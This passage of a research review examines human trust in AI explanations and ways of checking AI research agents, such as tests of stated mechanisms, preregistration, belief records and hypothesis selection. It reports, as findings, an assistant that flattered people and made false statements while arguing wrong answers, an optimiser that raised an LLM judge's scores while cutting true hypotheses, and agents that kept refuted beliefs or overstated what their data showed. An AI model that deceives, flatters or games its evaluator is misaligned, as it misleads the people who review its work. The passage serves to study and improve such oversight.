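Palod and colleagues say that traces and justifications increased false trust, but by their measure, shown in the last column, it was highest when participants saw no explanation. They suggest that people who saw only an answer had no way to tell whether it was right. Traces did fairly well, since participants who saw them accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. Justifications did worse, because they raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but also raised acceptance of wrong ones by about 4.

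Palod and colleagues recommend giving people arguments for and against an answer, the condition with the lowest false trust. They say people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones only in this condition, but in their figures the summaries had the same effect to a smaller degree. The differences are also uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and a 7-point gap between two groups could easily be due to chance.

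The helpfulness ratings are more informative about appeal. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Accepted if helpful | Accepted if unhelpful | Right if helpful | Right if unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 57% | 87% | 36% | 55% | 44% |
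| Summary of the trace | 64% | 77% | 25% | 52% | 47% |
| Justification | 83% | 69% | 50% | 51% | 47% |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 60% | 51% | 53% | 43% |

Answers were 11 percentage points more likely to be right when participants found the trace helpful, but participants were 51 points more likely to accept them. They seem to have treated a feeling of understanding as stronger evidence than it was. However, they rated each explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right. When participants saw arguments for and against an answer, acceptance was only 9 points higher for explanations they found helpful, about the same as the difference in accuracy.

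Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came closer to varying the appeal of an explanation while holding the evidence fixed. Their 320 participants each made 20 predictions about either whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. They all saw a table of facts about each person and GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw nothing more, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o wrote the explanations from the same facts, so they gave participants little or no new evidence.

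Participants followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. The increase for persuasive explanations was not statistically significant, and extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people distrusted their exaggerations. Accuracy did not measurably change in any condition. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

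An equal increase in following right and wrong predictions would still have helped slightly, because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If participants had followed an extra 5% of each, they would have gained 3.5 correct answers per hundred and lost 1.5. An experiment of this size could easily miss a net gain of two points. The explanations may therefore have helped a little overall, but only because GPT-4o was usually right, not because they helped people notice its errors.

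### Learning when to distrust an assistant

Marusich and colleagues told participants the right answer after every decision, which gave them a chance to learn how far to trust the AI. People who review new research rarely get that chance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who learned the right answers with people who didn't.

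Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball or the earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. In the first three experiments, this was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a given answer, whether right or wrong. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it then changed the participant's answer.

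| Last question | Told the right answers? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

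In Experiment 3, everyone the assistant persuaded gave up a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of. Participants who had learned the right answers trusted the assistant less after it had misled them four times. For those who had not, the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even participants who recognised that the assistant was unreliable didn't always act on it. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it persuaded 61% of them.

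In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct. The message changed 17% of their answers, while conversations with the assistant changed 42%. Jones and colleagues can't attribute all of that difference of about 25 points to the explanations. The assistant also flattered people, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across the experiments. When the assistant argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations, so participants were often responding to false evidence as well as to an appealing explanation.

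### What peer reviewers reward

The participants so far were mostly students and members of the public. To find out what professional reviewers reward, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, collected papers, scores and comments for 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, most of them in computer science. (Some of the same researchers later ran the survey on null hypotheses.) They concluded that reviewers reward storytelling but seldom mention it. Their main analysis worked as follows:

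1. GPT-4o turned each paper into a long, structured summary.
2. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs of papers in which one had scored clearly higher than the other at the same conference.
3. A language model read 50 of the pairs and proposed five reasons for the difference, such as that the lower-scored paper was less rigorous.
4. A model then judged whether each reason applied to each pair.
5. The researchers repeated steps 3 and 4 with pairs that no reason had explained. After four rounds, the model's 20 reasons covered 97% of the pairs.

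Bao and colleagues also asked a model to list likely reasons without seeing any papers, and had GPT-4o record which reasons appeared in the human reviewers' comments. The first five rows of the table show the reasons that gained the most importance once the model saw papers, which they describe as storytelling and context. The last two rows show reasons that were among those that lost the most importance.

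| Fault in the lower-scored paper | Frequency in lists made without papers | Pairs it explained | Reviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few links to neighbouring fields | 6% | 77% | 1% |
| Requires too much background knowledge | 2% | 59% | 7% |
| Says too little about social and ethical issues | 18% | 55% | 2% |
| Presentation too complicated | 14% | 50% | 45% |
| Unclear place in the literature | 30% | 65% | 50% |
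| Lack of theoretical rigour | 92% | 18% | 57% |
| Too little testing of robustness | 84% | 28% | 53% |

"Storytelling" is a loose label for these reasons, since none is about whether a paper tells a connected causal story. Reviewers also mentioned two of the five reasons in about half of their comments, so those two were hardly hidden.

A more serious weakness is that a language model both proposed the reasons and decided where they applied. The scores came from people, but if the model judged that a high-scoring paper had more links to other fields, that doesn't show that reviewers rewarded those links. It may also be easier for the model to detect a mention of psychology than to check a proof, and Bao and colleagues say it was less confident when judging rigour. Models from other companies gave similar results, but they may share the same biases because they were trained on similar text.

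The 97% coverage is weak support because 20 reasons give a judge many chances to say yes. A judge that ignored the papers and said yes to each reason at random one time in five would "explain" about 99% of the pairs.

In the reviewers' own comments, however, praise for qualities such as novelty, rigour and fair comparisons went with higher scores, while praise for presentation or links to other fields was not detectably associated with scores. The comments explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that unstated rules account for much of the rest, but labelling errors and differences in how strictly reviewers grade could also explain it. The study is therefore better evidence of what language models detect in successful papers than of what reviewers reward without saying so. A direct test of reviewers could use Weisberg and colleagues' design, randomly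 assigning them versions of a paper with the same methods and results but more or less appealing interpretations.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made a broader argument about scientists in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Scientists hope that AI will overcome their own limits of time, attention and objectivity, so they are inclined to trust it.
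2. People easily mistake access to knowledge for understanding of their own.
3. Scientists who rely on AI may therefore think they understand a phenomenon better than they do.
4. They may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool, and believe that the tool has no point of view.
5. If enough scientists work this way, science will produce more results while understanding less.

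Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions to argue for a given answer. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, before it had any track record, the figures were 83% and 50%. Trust in AI therefore starts high, at least in this setting, but participants may have trusted GPT-5's arguments more than they trusted AI in general. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. The experimenters called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", although 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

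Palod and colleagues' ratings support the second and third steps. A separate model wrote the justifications after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of R1's reasoning. Yet participants said that 83% of the justifications helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, compared with 57% of R1's own traces. This looks like an illusion of understanding about how the AI worked, not about the physics or chemistry in the problem. None of these experiments tested whether people understood the subject as well as they thought they did.

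In one experiment, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and then to write out how the devices work. Most lowered their ratings afterwards. Researchers could use the same test to check whether scientists understand a mechanism from an AI report as well as they think they do.

On the fourth step, Horne and colleagues found that scientists consider too few hypotheses even without AI. AI would make this worse only if it narrowed the range further. Models propose few null hypotheses, which suggests that it could, but a scientist who uses a model's list to supplement their own would end up with more hypotheses. The fifth step is a prediction about science as a whole, which no short experiment can test.

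### Scientists reviewing AI research

None of the experiments with AI explanations tested scientists reviewing research. Most participants spent under an hour on questions with known answers and had little or no money at stake. A scientist can spend days on a report, look at the data and ask for another experiment, and doesn't have to choose between two answers.

Knowledge of the subject should help. It seems to have protected Weisberg and colleagues' experts, and Tworek and Cimpian argue it should also reduce the bias towards inherent causes, because experts can more easily recall facts about context. In Jones and colleagues' pooled results, people who were 50% sure of their answer were about as easy to persuade of a false claim as of a true one. Among people who were 90% sure, true claims had an advantage of about 17 points. Experts can also reject a plausible account when they have reason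 to, as they did with 8 of Kosmos's 19 syntheses, although that doesn't show how many false ones they accepted.

Confidence protects people only when they are right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Experts should do better on settled questions, but new research often concerns questions on which they too could be confidently wrong.

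Participants' liking for effortful thinking predicted whether they resisted persuasion, but their own ratings of their expertise in physics, logic and probability didn't. Only 3% of those ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real specialists, but it suggests that general familiarity with a subject isn't enough to protect a reviewer. This matters because a single AI report can draw on several fields, and its reviewer may be a specialist in only one of them. In the other fields, the reviewer is in the same position as the chemists who had to explain astrophysics.

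Scientists may also wait years to find out whether a claim they accepted was true, or never find out. This resembles the conditions in which Jones and colleagues' participants failed to learn that the assistant was always wrong. Reviewers may also face more persuasive arguments than the participants did, because these experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and newer models have overtaken them all.

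Even a good reviewer will accept many false claims if most of the claims they see are false. Palod and colleagues made the AI right exactly half the time, and participants who saw reasoning traces accepted 75% of true claims and 54% of false ones. If a reviewer accepts claims at those rates and 90% of an agent's claims are true, only about 7% of the accepted claims will be false. If the agent mostly proposes new mechanisms and only 20% of them are true, 74% of the accepted ones will be false. Even a much better reviewer, who accepts 90% of true claims and only 20% of false ones, would be wrong about 47% of the mechanisms they accept when only 20% are true.

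## Checks for AI research assistants

A check that removes false claims before review helps even if the reviewer gets no better at spotting them. In the last example, 47% of the mechanisms that the better reviewer accepted were false. If a check first removes 70% of the false mechanisms and 10% of the true ones, that figure falls to 23%.

This assumes that the check and the reviewer don't make the same mistakes. A second reader, human or model, who judges how convincing a report sounds may accept the claims that would fool the reviewer. A check that compares a claim with data, or with something the agent committed to earlier, is less likely to repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

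### Two tests of a mechanism

The neighbouring-setting test catches mechanisms that an agent states as general rules after looking at only some conditions. Eulig proposed it after the detector study, and it works as follows:

1. Find the agent's stated reason why its measure works.
2. Turn that reason into a prediction about direction at a nearby setting that the agent did not use to support the claim.
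3. Get data for that setting, either from the agent's own files or from one more simulation.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a human reviewer.

One Gemini 2.5 Flash agent argued that arrival times should vary more for electrons than for muons at every distance. The electrons did have the wider spread at 10 metres, with 5.68 nanoseconds against 4.73 for the muons. But the muons had the wider spread at 20 metres (10.25 nanoseconds against 9.10) and at 25 metres (8.84 against 6.61).

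The test flagged four of the seven runs that had a correct result but the wrong mechanism. It needs only the agent's claim and trustworthy data at a second setting, so researchers can use it on unanswered questions.

It could not flag the three open-ended runs, because those agents had said that their measures worked only at some distances. For these runs, Eulig used the agents' own data to recompute the decisive quantity, the share of photons arriving in the first nanosecond. This test flagged all three runs because the result contradicted the agents' explanation. However, the checker has to know the right quantity in advance. Four of the five Claude agents with the five-step prompt also calculated an early share, but they used windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, which blurred the difference. A checker who chose one of those windows could have missed the error too.

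Eulig devised both tests after classifying the runs, so catching seven out of seven is weak evidence of how they would do on new ones. Noise can also mislead a checker. At 25 metres muons have the wider spread on average, but the order was reversed in 5 of 26 single simulations, so a checker with one simulation would reject a correct prediction about a fifth of the time. One of the four flags was partly luck, because it came from a reversal like this, which disappeared when Eulig pooled the runs. That agent's rule was still wrong, because the spreads are nearly equal at 10 metres.

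Passing the test is weak evidence that a mechanism is right. A wrong mechanism with a 50% chance of predicting the correct direction in each test has a 12.5% chance of passing three independent tests. The tests also assume that the effect is real, which null models like the random-gene comparisons can check.

### Committing in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. This catches claims that were fitted to the data afterwards. If an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level for effects that don't exist, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result, and it can then write a mechanism to explain it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI systems register their hypotheses in a machine-readable public database before any simulation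 or laboratory test.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built a similar commitment into software for brain-imaging research. A language model turns a question into a plan, such as comparing the size of the hippocampus in people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The software locks the plan before reading any outcomes, and ordinary code runs the analysis. Five fixed rules then decide whether the agent may report the result as confirmed:

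| Possible error | Rule |
|---|---|
| The agent tried many tests and reported the best | The result stays significant after a correction for every test |
| The groups came from different scanners or sites | The analysis adjusts for any such difference that researchers measured |
| The sample was too small | The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| The result depends on arbitrary choices | At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree |
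| The result was a fluke | It appears again in separate data |

If the plan lists one test but the log lists 40, the result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.00125 (0.05/40) under the Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use for multiple tests.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 489 claims, including 150 with a deliberate flaw. It supported at most 3% of the flawed claims, while LLM judges and simple rules such as "p below 0.05" accepted 23% to 38%. The LLM judges accepted differences that came from the scanning site even when given evidence of the problem. The comparison favours the system, because the flawed claims broke the same requirements that its rules enforce. The system also recovered at most 61% of the claims that published research supports, so it withheld many effects that are probably real. It only tests whether an effect exists, so an agent could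 pass all five rules and then add an untested reason why the hippocampus was smaller.

A locked plan gives little protection if the researcher has already seen how the analysis turns out. This is easy when a language model does the measuring, for instance by labelling thousands of texts, because the researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired answer and then register that prompt. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest using a model that doesn't exist yet:

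1. Settle the prompts and settings on current models.
2. Register them, along with rules for unusable answers and for which future models will qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

Researchers tested whether repeating an analysis on the next model released would catch false results. They used two questions with known answers: how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, which should be none, and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. They used 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. A result counted as false if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day as the lower-calorie one in at least 53% of 100 pairs. The next model did not repeat 17 of the 23 false results about reviews (73.9%) or 32 of the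 44 about food (72.7%). In the researchers' own preregistered run, six of seven false results were not repeated. Real effects were about as easy to detect as when researchers repeated the analysis on the same model, and the median wait for a new model was about 10 days.

Despite these figures, a misleading prompt may work on more than one model. On the reviews, a prompt that misled one model was about twice as likely as average to mislead the next. By a count from the published results, about 12% of all usable combinations gave a false result, while 26% of the false results carried over. For the food question the figures were 24% and 27%, so most of those false results look like chance. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Preregistration still helps against chance results, because the researcher gets only one try. A researcher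 free to choose the prompt could have found a false result on four of the six models released after the registration.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers studying AI models can stop early, switch outcomes or report selectively, just as they can with human participants. Its proposal would suit studies of the models themselves, including tests of whether they prefer simple explanations. It doesn't apply to an agent analysing a fixed set of laboratory measurements, and it doesn't test mechanisms.

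### Recording beliefs during an investigation

An agent that explores a new problem can't register every hypothesis at the start, because it should change its mind as results come in. The risk is that it ignores a result or keeps a hypothesis that it has already refuted. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, try to prevent this by making the agent keep a record:

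1. The record lists each hypothesis and marks every experiment as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral.
2. After each new result or hypothesis, the model divides 100% of its belief among the hypotheses.
3. When it needs a new hypothesis, it drafts four and chooses one by how well it fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction.
4. Before it submits an answer, it reads the whole record and can revise, run more experiments or confirm.

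For the agent that submitted an isopropyl ester after rejecting it, a record like this would have shown a conflict beside the final answer.

Yu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on problems about altered physical laws, in 243 runs with the record and 243 without it. With the record, cases where the agent recognised contrary evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% of runs to 9.5%. Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents explored too narrowly almost as often with the record (14.8%) as without it (16.9%).

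Recording beliefs accounted for only part of the improvement. The full system found the right law in 60.9% of these problems. That share fell to 57.7% without the belief updates, to 54.6% without the final review as well, and to 47.8% without the choice among four candidates. In a set of chemistry problems, removing the belief updates lowered accuracy more, from 79.0% to 67.9%.

The model assigns the belief percentages itself, so a preference for attractive explanations could distort them. The marks for support and conflict are harder to distort, because each hypothesis is a small program that the system can run on past experiments. Better predictions also did not guarantee better explanations. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the record cut prediction error on another set of physics problems to about a tenth of its previous level, but the score for the agent's written explanations fell slightly, from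 0.539 to 0.506. An overseer who reads the record should therefore check the explanation separately.

### Letting a model choose

A model can also act as a filter by choosing which of many hypotheses to pursue. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested two ways of doing this on 1,323 published papers. For each paper, models received the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own. In one method, GPT-5 read all 16 and listed the five most plausible. In the other, a smaller model saw each hypothesis separately, and the researchers measured how predictable it found the text:

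score = −(1/n) × Σ log P(word i | background, question and earlier words)

Here n is the number of words or pieces of words, and the hypothesis with the lowest score ranks first. Seven small models, using this score and a variant of it, ranked the published hypothesis first 33.0% of the time on average. GPT-5 ranked it first 16.6% of the time, and guessing would do so 6.25% of the time.

These results are poor evidence that the score detects truth. The answer counted as correct was the published hypothesis, which might be false. Experts had written it, so it may have been worded more naturally than the alternatives, as Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge. The best result, 53.1%, came from one of the smallest models, which would be surprising if the task depended mainly on scientific knowledge. A score that rewards predictable text could favour familiar explanations over better supported ones.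 Rewriting all 16 hypotheses in the same style would show how much of the advantage comes from wording.

One of the comparisons also makes GPT-5 look worse than it was. Rajwal and colleagues report that GPT-5 ranked the published hypothesis above an alternative only 37.4% of the time, which they call worse than random. But they counted the published hypothesis as last whenever GPT-5 left it out of its top five. Under that rule, a judge choosing at random would score about 27%.

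Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used hypotheses that they could check exactly against a table of the measured accuracy of every neural network in a certain family. Each hypothesis was that one design change helps more, or less, when another part of the network has a certain setting. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 were true.

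Claude Sonnet either proposed ten hypotheses directly or drafted 30 and then chose ten in a separate step. The instructions for that step were to keep hypotheses that it thought at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. To see whether it was just choosing easy ones, Yang and Shi asked a panel of other models how probable every hypothesis was, and corrected the answers for systematic over- and underconfidence. They then calculated:

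excess truth = number of true hypotheses − number the panel expected to be true

The table gives averages over 24 runs per method. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | True, out of 10 | Panel's expectation | Excess truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose ten directly | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Draft 30, keep the likeliest ten | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Draft 30, keep those that other models would doubt | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

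The selection step raised the share of true hypotheses only slightly, from 79% to 83%, but the hypotheses it chose were ones the panel had rated much less likely. Among hypotheses of the same type, those that Sonnet kept were true more often than those it discarded. This preregistered result is evidence that a model's judgements can correlate with the truth, including on points that other models rate as doubtful.

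The result comes from one model and one table, and it depends heavily on a few hypotheses that recurred across runs. In the main comparison, the gain over direct proposals almost disappeared without the ten most influential hypotheses. The reason for the gain is also uncertain, because the selection step apparently didn't produce it in the way its instructions describe. When Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet how likely each hypothesis was, it rated only 27% of those it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had discarded.

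The study also found that optimising for a judge's approval can reduce the share of hypotheses that are true. An automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions to raise an LLM judge's scores for novelty and quality. The new instructions banned the two types of hypothesis that were most often true, on the grounds that experts would find them obvious. For Claude Opus, the judge's average score rose from 8.25 to 8.88 out of 20, while the share of true hypotheses fell from 87% to 28%. The share fell by roughly half or more for all three models tested, on this table and on another. These results all come from a single set of optimised instructions.

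Preregistration did not catch a flaw in Yang and Shi's original score for surprising truths. The score passed three rounds of preregistered tests before an outside audit found that it could not credit true hypotheses of the form "this change helps less".

### Agreement with a published explanation

An overseer might check an agent by asking it to explain something that researchers have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this with an agent that studies attention heads, parts of a language model that pass information between words. In one task, a small model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the agent has to work out what each head contributes. On six such tasks, the agent's explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but the match was weak evidence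 that its research was sound for several reasons:

- **Memory.** Claude Opus 4.1, which ran the agent, could list the heads in the Mary and John task and their published roles without doing any experiments.
- **Guessing.** In other tasks it could infer a plausible answer from the question alone.
- **Errors in the published answer.** Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous word. In 150 new examples, that word received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that disagreed would have lost marks for a reasonable answer.
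- **Method.** A version that read a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own scored about as well, so the comparison gave no credit for testing hypotheses.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was using its data by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, then dropped sharply. Memory alone can't explain the drop. Accuracy may have stayed stable until then because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still see the pattern through the noise.

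They also tried a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On average, the agent's groups of heads did better than random groups and worse than the experts' groups in all five tasks. As with a compact proof, the result depends on the network and not on how familiar the explanation sounds. But the check tests only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

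### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, a program can settle whether an argument is correct. A proof checker accepts a proof, whether written by a person or an AI, only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the proof's elegance has no effect on whether it passes. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier used the proof checker Coq to finish a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups whose original proof filled about 255 pages. Human readers can miss a gap in an argument that long, but a checker would reject it.

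Even after a formal proof has been checked, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and a correct proof may give little understanding of why the theorem is true. Experimental science has no equivalent of proof checking, because no set of logical rules leads from measurements to their cause. An overseer has to break a scientific claim into parts and ask for evidence for each.

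### A worked review

Suppose an AI agent running a plant laboratory reports that blue light at night protects tomatoes from grey mould by activating defences that depend on salicylic acid, a plant hormone. It kept 20 seedlings in a chamber with blue lamps and 20 in a chamber without them. The mould infected 5 of the seedlings with blue lamps and 14 of those without (p = 0.010).

| Part of the claim | Evidence so far | What the overseer asks for |
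|---|---|---|
| Observed effect: fewer infections under blue light | One chamber of each kind | A repeat in several chambers, with the lamps swapped between them |
| Mechanism claim: salicylic acid defences | Earlier papers, but no measurements | Experiments that would turn out differently under rival explanations |
| Claimed range: tomatoes | Seedlings of one variety, for two weeks | Trials on other varieties and older plants, or narrower wording |

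The overseer first checks whether the effect is real. The log shows that the agent compared six measures of plant health and reported only this one. The p-value of 0.010 misses the threshold of 0.0083 required after correcting for six tests. The calculation also treats the 40 seedlings as independent, although each group shared the air in one chamber. A patch of spores in the unlit chamber could have caused the whole difference. A null model made by shuffling the seedlings' labels would not reveal this, so the overseer asks for the repeat and has the agent register infection as its only outcome.

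To check the proposed mechanism, the overseer needs rival explanations, and a model asked to argue for and against the claim might suggest some. One is that the lamps warmed and dried the leaves, depriving the grey mould of the moisture it needs. A quick recomputation from the agent's own humidity log shows that leaves stayed wet for two hours a night in the lit chamber and seven in the other. The lamps therefore changed both light and moisture, and as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that changes several things at once has observed a difference but has not tested its hypothesis. Another rival explanation is that blue light damages the mould directly.

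*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the next step as finding an observable difference among the competing hypotheses and then an experiment that can reveal it. Two experiments would be enough to separate the three explanations here. One keeps all the leaves wet with a humidifier, which is also a neighbouring-setting test. The other uses tomatoes engineered to break down salicylic acid.

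| Explanation | All leaves wet | Plants without salicylic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Salicylic acid defences | Light still protects | Light does not protect |
| Drier leaves | Light does not protect | Light still protects |
| Direct damage to the mould | Light still protects | Light still protects |

If the agent ran only the humidifier experiment and the light still protected the plants, it could rule out drying as the whole explanation, but it could not claim that salicylic acid was responsible.

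The overseer can also estimate how far the original sentence goes beyond the evidence. Suppose they think the effect has a 60% chance of being real, the mechanism has a 30% chance of being right if the effect is real, and both have a 50% chance of holding for tomatoes in general if they hold here. The whole sentence then has a 9% chance of being true. Until the new results are in, the agent should report only that grey mould infected 5 of 20 seedlings in the lit chamber and 14 of 20 in the unlit one, and list the three explanations as untested.
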